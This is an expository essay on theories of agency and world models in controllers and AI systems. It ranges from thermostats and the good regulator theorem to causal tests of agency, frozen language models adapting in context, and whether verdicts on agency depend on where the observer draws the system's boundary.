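Suppose that the weather is either cold or mild. In mild weather, a house stays at 20 degrees without heating. In cold weather, either a gas boiler or an electric heater would bring it to exactly 20. A regulator that always uses the boiler in cold weather is as good as possible, because the temperature never varies. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between the boiler and the heater does equally well, but no better. Conant and Ashby prove that randomising never improves on the best fixed rule, so there is always a best regulator that has one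 response for each state of the system. They call such a regulator a model because its responses mirror the system's states, usually in less detail.

This is less than the title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", which excludes the one with the coin. Richens and Everitt (2024) object in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the fixed rule can also be trivial. If the house were so well insulated that it never needed heating, "do nothing" would be a fixed rule, and a switch stuck in the off position would count as a model of the weather. Entropy is also a strange standard, because a house that is always at 5 degrees scores as well as one that is always at 20.

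### A model of the disturbance

The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, is a more demanding result from control theory. It applies to controllers that remove an error completely and still do so if the heater's strength or some other property of the system changes slightly. Such a controller must contain a part that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance it counteracts.

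The thermostat described earlier doesn't qualify, since it leaves the room at 18 degrees in freezing weather. Suppose instead that its output rises while the room is below 20 degrees and falls while it is above. In steady freezing weather, the room settles at exactly 20, with an output of 20 units. If the heater is half as strong, the output settles at 40 units and the room still reaches 20. When there is no error, the output stays constant, as a steady outside temperature does. This ability to hold a constant value is the thermostat's "model" of the weather. This model isn't enough if the outside temperature rises by a degree every hour, because the output then has to keep falling, which requires a constant error. To remove an error caused by the daily temperature cycle, the controller needs a part that can oscillate once a day by itself.

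Here "model" means a copy of how the disturbance behaves over time. This requirement constrains what the controller contains, and a switch stuck in the off position would not meet it. But the copy represents the weather, not the effects of the thermostat's own output. If somebody reverses the heater, the improved thermostat increases its output as the room gets colder and never corrects the mistake. The thermostat therefore has an internal model but is not an agent by the causal account's criterion, and its model isn't the kind that Garrabrant requires.

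### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues defend the claim that every good regulator has a model by redefining "model". They consider a system whose internal state determines its action, and an environment that responds. An observer chooses which combined states of the system and environment count as good. The system is a good regulator if there is some set of good combinations that it never leaves once it is inside. They prove that the observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them correctly as new information comes in.

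A thermostat is a simple example. Every minute, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. A sensor then reports whether the room is below 20 degrees, and the thermostat switches the heater on if it is and off if it isn't. Suppose the observer wants the room to stay between 15 and 25 degrees. She can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is somewhere from 15 to 19 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is from 20 to 25. If the thermostat starts with the first belief and heats the room for a minute, it should conclude that the room is now between 16 and 20. If the sensor still reports that the room is below 20, that leaves 16 to 19. The thermostat stays on, which represents the slightly vaguer belief of 15 to 19. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting, but not a belief that rules out something still possible.

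The observer could also have picked a smaller set, in which the room alternates between 19 and 20 degrees. "On" would then mean that the room is at exactly 19. Nothing in the thermostat determines which interpretation is right, and Virgo and colleagues stress that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. The observer can't choose freely, though, because no such interpretation works with a reversed heater, which would take the room out of the permitted range.

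The theorem of Virgo and colleagues also covers a doorstop. Because a doorstop has only one internal state, an observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it, that everything is in a good state and will remain so. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, whose beliefs change with every clue. They don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. The rock in the pipe is much like the doorstop, so a system can reliably reach a target with only a trivial model.

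The proof applies only to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, but otherwise needs few assumptions. In an earlier paper on the internal model principle, the same four researchers had to assume that the controller could observe everything about the system it controlled. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) had set a stricter standard. It requires a system's internal states to represent probabilistic beliefs that change exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and its actions to be the best ones for some goal given those beliefs. The beliefs must be consistent but can be false, so even a machine with no outputs can meet the requirement on beliefs while "believing" that it influences the world.

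This notion of a model suits the compression account, in which the observer also supplies the environment that an agent description refers to. It doesn't show that the system contains anything like Garrabrant's model, because the beliefs are part of a description that fits the system's behaviour.

### Doing well in many versions of the world

The results on regulation concern a system that follows one rule under a single set of dynamics or, for the internal model principle, under slight variations of it. The causal account's test for agency is whether the rule itself changes when the dynamics do. Richens and Everitt adopt this idea of an agent from Kenton and colleagues, and ask what an agent must have learned if it does well after many changes in the dynamics. They measure performance by regret, the shortfall in expected utility.

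Their main theorem is that if an agent makes the best decision after every change in a large class, its decisions determine the causal model of everything that affects its utility. These changes include setting a variable to a fixed value, swapping or shifting its values, and making one of several such changes at random with known probabilities. The model specifies which variables affect which others and how strongly. An investigator can recover it even for variables that neither she nor the agent can observe.

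The method is to find the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the mouse picks a side on a floor without ice, and the investigator knows that it wants cheese but doesn't know the probability *q* that the cheese is on the right. She leaves a fraction *m* of the rounds unchanged and puts the cheese on the left in the rest. If the mouse knows this, it should expect to find the cheese with probability *mq* on the right and 1 − *mq* on the left. A perfectly rational mouse switches sides when *mq* is one half. If it switches at *m* = 5/9, then *q* is 0.9.

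To find causal links, the investigator repeats this with other variables fixed at different values. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor decides whether to give pain relief to patients who may have either of two diseases that nobody can observe directly. The investigator could first make sure that nobody has disease *X*, and use the doctor's decisions to work out how common disease *Y* is. She would then do the same after making sure that everybody has *X*. If the two answers differ, *X* affects *Y*.

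The theorem assumes that the investigator knows the agent's utility function and that her list of variables includes all common causes. It also assumes that no single policy is best in every version of the world, because an agent with such a policy would have no reason to adapt. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that its utility depends on, which is true of somebody who predicts the weather but not of somebody who steers a ship. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like the ship, because this assumption mostly simplifies the proofs. The theorem holds for "almost all" decision problems. The exceptions require exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much a payoff varies but not its average.

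Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem allows some regret. The investigator then recovers an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret as long as the regret is small. She may miss weak causal links but won't find any that don't exist. A third theorem shows the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find low-regret policies, including for goals the original agent never had.

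Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which affected the other. The simulated agent chose at random between its two options whenever the worse one was within the permitted regret. Even when the permitted regret was 30 per cent of the original difference in expected utility between the options, the method found the right direction of influence in about 90 per cent of the environments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that the method tolerates errors by the agent, but not that any trained AI system would do well enough across all the changes for the method to work.

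### What the mouse would take instead

A similar experiment can reveal what the mouse on the ice expects, although its move affects its position and so falls outside the assumptions of the theorem. As before, the floor carries the mouse where it chose to go with probability *p*, and the cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability

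0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.8*p* + 0.1.

The experimenter now offers the mouse an alternative, a sure reward worth *c* on a scale where the cheese is worth 1. The mouse should go right if *c* is less than 0.8*p* + 0.1 and take the sure reward if *c* is greater. If she raises *c* gradually and the mouse switches at 0.70, then 0.8*p* + 0.1 = 0.70, so *p* = 0.75. She can therefore work out how slippery the mouse takes the floor to be by watching it choose between a gamble and a sure reward.

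If the mouse sometimes accepts an option that is worse by up to 0.04, it may switch anywhere between 0.66 and 0.74. Her estimate of *p* could then be anything from 0.70 to 0.80. The possible error is the permitted regret divided by 0.8, so it grows in proportion to the regret, as in the second theorem. "Almost all" excludes coincidences such as the cheese being equally often on both sides. In that case the mouse would find the cheese half the time whatever the ice was like, and she could learn nothing about *p* from its choices.

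The calculation also assumes that the mouse knows where the cheese usually is. If it believed that *q* was 0.8, switching at 0.70 would imply that it estimated *p* at 0.83. To separate the two beliefs, the experimenter could let the mouse know that the cheese will always be on the right. Going right then succeeds with probability *p*, so a mouse that switches at 0.75 in this case and at 0.70 in the original one must estimate *p* at 0.75 and *q* at 0.9.

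A mouse could switch at 0.70 in the original world without knowing anything about ice. It might just remember that going right has worked 70 per cent of the time. The experimenter would still calculate that *p* is 0.75, but only because she knows how the ice and the cheese combine. If she then announces that the cheese will always be on the right, a mouse with separate estimates for the ice and the cheese immediately demands 0.75 to give up the gamble. A mouse that remembers only its success rate continues to accept 0.70 until it has played enough rounds to discover that it now succeeds more often. So a single switching point is weak evidence of a model, and correct switching points in worlds the mouse has not yet experienced are much stronger evidence.

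### New goals in the same world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the world fixed and change the agent's goal. A goal may have several steps, such as reaching one state, then taking a certain action, then reaching another state. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. They assume that the agent can see the whole state of the world and does not act at random. They also assume that the world has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, and that every state is reachable from every other.

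By "world model" they mean an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that an investigator who sees only the agent's policy can estimate each of these probabilities with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

If *P* is 0.25 and the agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate for goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 0.065. At depth 1,001, this limit falls to about 0.02. Even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 1,001, the error is at most about 0.06.

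The proof gives the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two ways. For example, a robot mouse that slides the wrong way on 25 per cent of its attempts might be told to choose between sliding at most *k* times in 20 attempts and sliding more than *k* times. Its first move shows which it has chosen. The chance of at most four slides is 0.41, and the chance of at most five is 0.62, so a competent robot chooses "more than" when *k* is 4 and "at most" when *k* is 5. That switch suggests a rate of about 5 in 20.

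Agents that optimise only for the next step don't need a model of the world. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a perfect agent of this type may put no limits on any of the probabilities. If the agent prefers one action to another, the first may be more likely to succeed, but its probability of success could still be anything. The mouse's single choice on the ice was more informative because the experimenter offered a payoff of known value as the alternative to the gamble.

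They also trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or can't see the whole state of the world. For agents that act at random, *δ* must be less than one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two ways of satisfying each goal would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. For example, if the robot would rather stay on course for four attempts in a row than slide on its next attempt, but would rather slide on its next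 attempt than stay on course for five, its rate of sliding must be between 24.5 and 27.6 per cent.

Cifuentes admits that his result for hidden states is strange, since it applies even to a world where every state looks the same to the agent. In his proof, the best agent works out at the start which of the two goals is more likely and then moves at random. Random movement is good enough because there is no time limit. The agent can achieve its goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

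Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the world, which the causal account tests for, requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose two variables always change together. An agent can pursue any goal involving them if it knows which combinations its actions lead to, even if it doesn't know which variable affects the other. But if someone is going to intervene on one of the variables, the agent has to know which affects the other.

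### Carrying information and using it

These theorems show that a policy carries enough information for somebody else to reconstruct the world's dynamics. Richens and colleagues note that this does not show how the agent uses the information, such as whether it plans with it, or what the agent knows. A table listing the best action for every goal would satisfy their theorem. An investigator could calculate all the probabilities from it, but choosing an action from the table would not involve predicting that action's consequences.

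Such a table would usually be impossibly large, because the number of goals grows extremely fast with their depth. An agent that can handle all of them must therefore store its knowledge more compactly, and a model of the world is an obvious way to do so. This makes an internal model likely, but the theorem doesn't prove that the agent has one. Its proof uses only about *n* goals for each probability, and a table could easily hold the answers to those.

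Finding out what a system represents requires looking inside it. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 study in which Li and colleagues examined a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This is evidence that the model uses the representation. The experiments by Arghal and colleagues on their language model did not provide evidence of this kind. But the Othello representation is of the present state of the board, whereas Garrabrant's agents need a model of what their actions lead to.

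The theorems also require much more of an agent than the causal account does. Under the causal account, the mouse doesn't have to adapt well to every possible change, and it can learn from new rounds after each one. Richens and Everitt are mainly interested in agents that adapt without further training, such as a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have already had a certain treatment, and who must prescribe correctly from the first day. For systems that do retrain, their result shows only that the old and new data together must contain the causal information. A mouse that relearns from scratch whenever the ice changes could therefore pass the causal account's test without having a model of the new ice beforehand. So could a recommender that developers retrain whenever people's reactions change. Its new policy gets its information about those reactions from the latest click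 records, and the old policy need not have contained any of it.

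## Does the verdict depend on where the system's boundary is drawn?

A recommender that changes only when developers retrain it passes the causal account's test if the retraining counts as part of the system, and fails it otherwise. The causal and compression accounts disagree most sharply about the network that picked moves for the Go program AlphaGo, and that disagreement rests on the same choice. Orseau and colleagues cite the network as an example of something that strongly invites the intentional stance although it only reacts to its input. It plays well even without searching through possible continuations. A mechanical description of the network would mostly be a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, its weights, whereas saying that it wants to win at Go takes only a few words.

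In reinforcement learning, a program is trained by reward, and the policy it learns is frozen after training. Kenton and colleagues therefore generally don't consider the policy an agent. They do consider the training process an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

Suppose somebody alters the Go software so that each of the network's stones lands on the mirror image of the point the network chose. The network receives the resulting position and picks another good point, but that stone lands in the wrong place too. If the network had been trained with this mirroring, it would have learned to pick the mirror image of the point it needed. Orseau and colleagues could still describe the frozen network as trying to win, since they allow an agent to have an imperfect model of its environment, but they would have to add that this agent never learns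 from its mistakes.

### Counting the maker

The policy adapts to the mirrored board if the experimenter introduces the change before training, but not if she does so afterwards. Including the creation process (the design, training or evolution that produced a system) means allowing the earlier change. Kenton and colleagues admit that this may seem inconvenient but think it is often necessary for detecting goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. They count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent for the same reason.

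This makes it very easy for an object to be part of an agent. A plumber might make a steel plug to stop the water in a pipe, while a steel ball of exactly the same shape rolls into an identical pipe by accident. The plumber would have made a larger plug for a wider pipe, so the plug with its creation process is an agent and the ball is not, although the two objects behave identically. If this verdict is justified because the first system includes a plumber, who is an agent anyway, then we learn nothing about the plug from it, and we would reach the same verdict for a spoon, an umbrella or AlphaGo's network.

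It is also unclear how far back a creation process goes. A training program produced the network, engineers produced the program, and human evolution produced the engineers. These don't all respond to the same changes. If the public had lost interest in Go, the training program would have produced the same network, but the engineers might have chosen another game. A modeller who includes the engineers may therefore find a different goal from one who includes only the training.

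Evolved traits raise the problem in another form. Bears would probably have thicker fur if winters had been colder for long enough, but not if fur made no difference to survival. Fur thickness therefore seems to meet both conditions for a terminal edge, which would make it a decision. In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' Alignment Forum post, Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that evolution in another world would have given humans different reflexes, so he attributed the decision behind a reflex to evolution. He gave the same answer about an ant that fights for its queen.

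Everitt also suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves rather than only through evolution, design or training. A human would qualify, because she can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably would not. He called these thoughts half-developed. The distinction would help with the plug example, since only the plumber is a proper agent. It also suggests that investigators should report what adapts and how long it takes. A person may respond to a change within seconds, a training run within weeks and a species over thousands of generations.

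Biehl and Virgo avoid these questions by ignoring how a system came about. They define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation of it as the solution to a decision problem in which part of the world is hidden. In one of their examples, the machine's internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. The machine takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and the other action otherwise, and each input changes the number by a fixed formula. They interpret the number as the machine's belief about which of two hidden states the world is in.

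Whether such an interpretation exists depends only on the machine, not on its surroundings or history. If somebody swapped the effects of the two actions, the machine would behave as before and still be an agent by this definition, but its beliefs would be false. Biehl and Virgo mention the creation process as a difference between their definition and that of Kenton and colleagues. Their definition also needs a boundary, because they assume that somebody has already marked off a machine with inputs, internal states and outputs.

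### Frozen weights and changing behaviour

Language models complicate the claim that a frozen policy doesn't adapt. Their weights usually stay fixed after training, but what they do depends on all the text in their input, which can include news about their situation or a record of earlier attempts. Researchers call it in-context reinforcement learning when a model improves in this way from past rewards. In the notation of *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), the policy in round *t* is

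π_θ(· | *q*, *C*_*t*),

where *θ* stands for the weights, *q* for the task and *C*_*t* for the context, which holds the earlier attempts and their rewards. The policy changes from round to round because *C*_*t* does, even though *θ* stays the same.

Kenton and colleagues (2022) don't discuss this case. Their statement about frozen policies covers networks like AlphaGo's, which have no input showing what their moves now do. But their appendix on the bandit algorithm suggests that the statement doesn't extend to language models. A bandit algorithm is a fixed program, and its policy differs in the second round only because it has stored the result of the first. If that counts as a change of policy, so should a change that a language model makes because its context contains earlier results. Kenton and colleagues also remark that one can tell a human about a change in plain words, and there seems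 to be no reason not to do the same for a language model.

The verdict still depends on how the modeller represents those words. Suppose a frozen language model moves a piece on a grid, and its input includes a note listing what each command does. The experimenter makes "up" move the piece down and corrects the note. If the diagram leaves out the note, the rule from the grid to the move has changed, and the procedure can find a decision. If the diagram includes the note as an object-level variable, the rule from the grid and the note to the move is the same as before, so the procedure finds none. The rule for writing the note does respond to the reversal, but the experimenter would write accurate notes even if they had no effect on the model, so that response fails the second condition for a terminal edge.

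A person who reads such notes could disappear from the diagram in the same way, because her way of turning notes into moves may be just as fixed during the experiment as the language model's. A modeller who wants to count people as agents should therefore treat what a system has already learned about its actions as part of its policy, and only what it observes in the current round as input. The repeated trials that Kenton and colleagues describe follow this convention. Under it, a frozen model can be an agent if it keeps its context between rounds, but not if its context is wiped after every round, unless somebody tells it about the change.

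Experiments suggest that language models adapt in context, though it is less clear that they do so for the sake of an outcome. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model a numerical reward after each answer, then prompted it again with all its earlier answers and rewards. Its answers improved as this record grew, even when the same model assigned the rewards. Song, Moeini and colleagues interpret this improvement as reinforcement learning. *TR-ICRL* (2026) proposes the related hypothesis that a fixed network implicitly carries out a reinforcement learning procedure as it processes its input.

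However, the full title of *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* claims that learning from a record of attempts and rewards is closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. If so, a model might improve by imitating good answers in its context without responding much to the rewards. An experimenter could test this by keeping the answers the same and reversing their rewards. A model that pursued reward would switch to the kinds of answer that scored badly before the reversal.

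*Semantic Context for Tool Orchestration* (2025) comes closer to the causal account's test. In one of its experiments, the requests stayed the same while the tools available to a language model changed. The model adapted well to a new calculator tool when it had full descriptions of the tools, but with only their names it adapted later and ended up with a larger total shortfall from the best possible choices. However, this experiment changed which actions were available, not what an existing action did. The causal account's test would require swapping the functions of two tools, keeping their names, and telling the model about the swap.

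Other systems consist of a frozen part and a part that learns. *OLIVIA* (2026) describes a frozen language model with a small decision layer that scores the available actions. Feedback on the chosen action updates only the decision layer, so the system learns from feedback only if its boundary includes that layer.

In *Library of Hands* (2026), between episodes, researchers change how a robot's commands move it, which is the kind of change the causal account requires. They call each arrangement a hand. The robot plans its movements with a frozen model that predicts the result of each action. Every five steps, the system uses this model to infer which action would explain the difference between two camera images. It compares the inferred actions with the commands it sent to estimate how commands now translate into movements and whether there is a delay. It then retrieves a matching hand from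 its library, or stores a new one, and plans its next commands accordingly.

A thermostat with such a library could cope with a reversed heater. If it called for 18 units of heat and the room behaved as if it had received −18, it would learn to reverse the sign of its commands. The whole system might count as an agent, although the frozen predictor alone would not. The method assumes that the predictor stays accurate and that the main mismatch is in the actions, so it would not be enough if the world itself came to work differently.

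### What the modeller leaves out

The note to the language model is one variable that affects the verdict. Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels "decision", "utility" and "chance variable" have meaning only relative to the variables in the model. If a modeller leaves out a utility, the procedure labels its parents as utilities instead, and if she leaves out a decision, the procedure labels its children as decisions.

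Their example is a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. The designer would draw a different blueprint if builders read blueprints differently, or if people measured temperature on another scale. Three modellers might represent this situation as follows:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
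| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction here. In the first model, the thermometer's mechanism is the rule that leads from a blueprint to a thermometer. In the second, it is whatever determines which thermometer gets built, including the designer's choice. The same name refers to different things in the two models, so their labels can differ without either being wrong.

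The number of agents can also depend on the level of detail. An actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts each action's reward. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 3 for one action and 5 for another. The actor picks the second, and the actual reward is 4. Kenton and colleagues take the actor's utility to be the critic's prediction for the chosen action, which is 5. The critic's utility is minus the square of its error, −(4 − 5)² = −1.

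If the experimenter changes how actions affect the world but holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor has no reason to change, because it chooses actions using only the critic's predictions. The critic has a reason to change those predictions. The procedure therefore finds two agents with different utilities, neither of which is the reward. If the modeller includes only the action, the state of the world and the reward, the critic becomes part of the hidden process that sets the actor's rule, and the procedure finds a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both diagrams accurate.

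The choice matters for safety. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had questioned using such diagrams to analyse incentives, because a modeller could plausibly draw the critic as the only agent. Applying the standard analysis to that diagram would lead to the wrong conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence the world or its reward. The procedure rules out that diagram, but the standard analysis doesn't apply to the correct one, which has two agents. Kenton and colleagues say a new concept would be needed to capture the joint influence of actor and critic. The simpler diagram, which treats the actor and critic together as one agent, already shows the incentive.

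In the forum discussion, Kenton said he expected the presence of agency to survive such simplifications, though not the number of agents or the labels. He had no results on this, and the paper warns that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds any agents. The frozen language model example supports this warning, because the model's decision disappears when the note is added to the diagram.

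In the assistance game, by contrast, the procedure wrongly merges the human and the robot even though the modeller has left nothing out. One remedy Kenton and colleagues suggest uses a condition called sufficient recall, under which a single agent's decision rules cannot depend on each other in a loop. Suppose the human can signal her preference by picking up a red or a blue cup. Her best signal depends on how the robot interprets the cups, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how she signals, which creates a loop. A single agent with a good memory would not need to signal its preferences to itself, so the loop is a reason to count two agents.

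### Does the diagram describe the system or the modeller?

Roman Leventov, in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post, doubted that their diagrams describe real systems. He argued that if a modeller can't intervene on a mechanism and knows it only through the variable it controls, the mechanism is a product of her imagination and "can be anything". In his view, only her belief about it really exists, and since observations shape beliefs, the arrow should run from the variable to the mechanism. In the example of the mouse on the ice, he would place all three mechanisms in the mouse's brain, because the mouse learns about the ice and the cheese by observing them.

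This conflates the slipperiness of the ice, the mouse's estimate of it and the modeller's estimate of it. The mechanism in the causal diagram is the real slipperiness, which can change while both estimates stay the same. For example, an experimenter could make the ice less slippery by scattering sand on the floor while the mouse and the modeller are asleep.

Leventov's objection has more force when nobody can intervene, as with the winters in which bears evolved. The modeller then draws an arrow because she thinks the fur would have turned out differently had someone intervened. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to make clear how to measure and intervene on every variable, including mechanisms. Leventov agreed with this but thought it contradicted much of the paper. The advice is certainly hard to follow for a creation process that ended long ago.

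Everitt answered a similar complaint in the same discussion. He had played down the importance of practical algorithms, and a reader pointed out that the paper repeatedly refers to causal experiments, empirical data and real systems. Everitt conceded that he had put his point too strongly. He wrote that it matters that experiments could detect agents in principle, because this grounds our thinking even when we can't run them. On this view, the arrow from winters to fur is a claim about what would have happened, and it can be right or wrong even if the modeller never finds out which.

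Leventov also objected that a reflective agent can change its policy because of a single event, without waiting for the next round. This objection is harder to answer, because Algorithm 1 returns an error if an object-level variable affects a mechanism. The modeller could divide the round into shorter ones, or treat the event as an observation and keep the policy fixed. But the second option may leave the diagram without an agent, as happened with the language model when the note became a variable.

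### Are some frames better than others?

The other accounts involve similar choices. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system and say that their question is relative to the observer. The odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle heading straight for a balloon is an agent, if agents and devices are treated as equally likely at the start. An observer who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against agents would see the same path and put the probability of an agent at only 48 per cent. Orseau and colleagues also suggest a prior that reflects the observer's background knowledge and computing power. More behaviour of the same kind would soon outweigh the 1,000 to 1 prior, but it would not determine whether the observer should study AlphaGo's network or its training.

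In Flint's account, the investigator chooses a closed system to examine. AlphaGo's network, the board and a weak opponent form an optimising system if they reach a win for the network from many positions, whatever the opponent plays. The network and its training program form another, and its target is a set of weights that play well. If somebody scrambles a few weights, further training will probably repair them, but a network that is only playing stays damaged. Flint would not expect any part of either system to be "the" optimiser.

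Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every verdict on agency depends on choices of this kind. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. An observer must make a choice before she can apply any of them:

- **Boundary.** If a person is holding a stick, the observer can count it as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
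- **Source of action.** A wall falls when a wrecking ball hits it, but the energy comes from the ball. The observer needs a set of causal variables to say where an action originates.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have exactly that as its goal. The observer needs some principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of the rule does.

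They call the four choices together a reference frame and describe them as arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof to future work.

On the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues for the claim that one plausible set of variables can reveal an agent where another reveals none. The thermometer and actor-critic examples don't show this, because every accurate version of them contains at least one agent. Kenton and colleagues' thermostat does change from agent to non-agent, but because of its creation process. The frozen language model supports Abel and colleagues better, and it also fits their point about adaptation.

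Much of this relativity is harmless. A passenger sitting in a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track, and people who know which is meant won't disagree. Similarly, AlphaGo adapts to the mirrored board if the system includes the network's training process, but not if the system is the network alone. Someone who accepts both of these claims has nothing more to learn about whether AlphaGo adapts.

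Abel and colleagues show that an observer must choose a frame, but she may still have good reasons for her choice. The claim that no frame is better than any other would be much stronger, and their argument does not establish it. They leave open how to choose, but suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could lead to a principle that favours frames with more predictive or explanatory power.

Such a principle would rule out some frames. If a modeller leaves the cheese out of the mouse's world, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its utility, and she will conclude that the mouse likes the right-hand square. When the experimenter moves the cheese to the left, she will wrongly expect the mouse to keep going right. Leaving the critic out of a model of an actor-critic system is less of a problem. The simpler model predicts that the system will choose different actions if different results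 bring reward, which is what happens once the critic has learned of the change.

The best choice of boundary can also depend on the purpose of the investigation. Engineers choosing a reward for a new system need to know how the learned policy would differ under each option, so they should include training within the boundary. If they are about to release a system that nobody will retrain, they need to know what it will do when its actions have unexpected effects, so they should draw the boundary around what they are releasing, including any memory or context it will keep.
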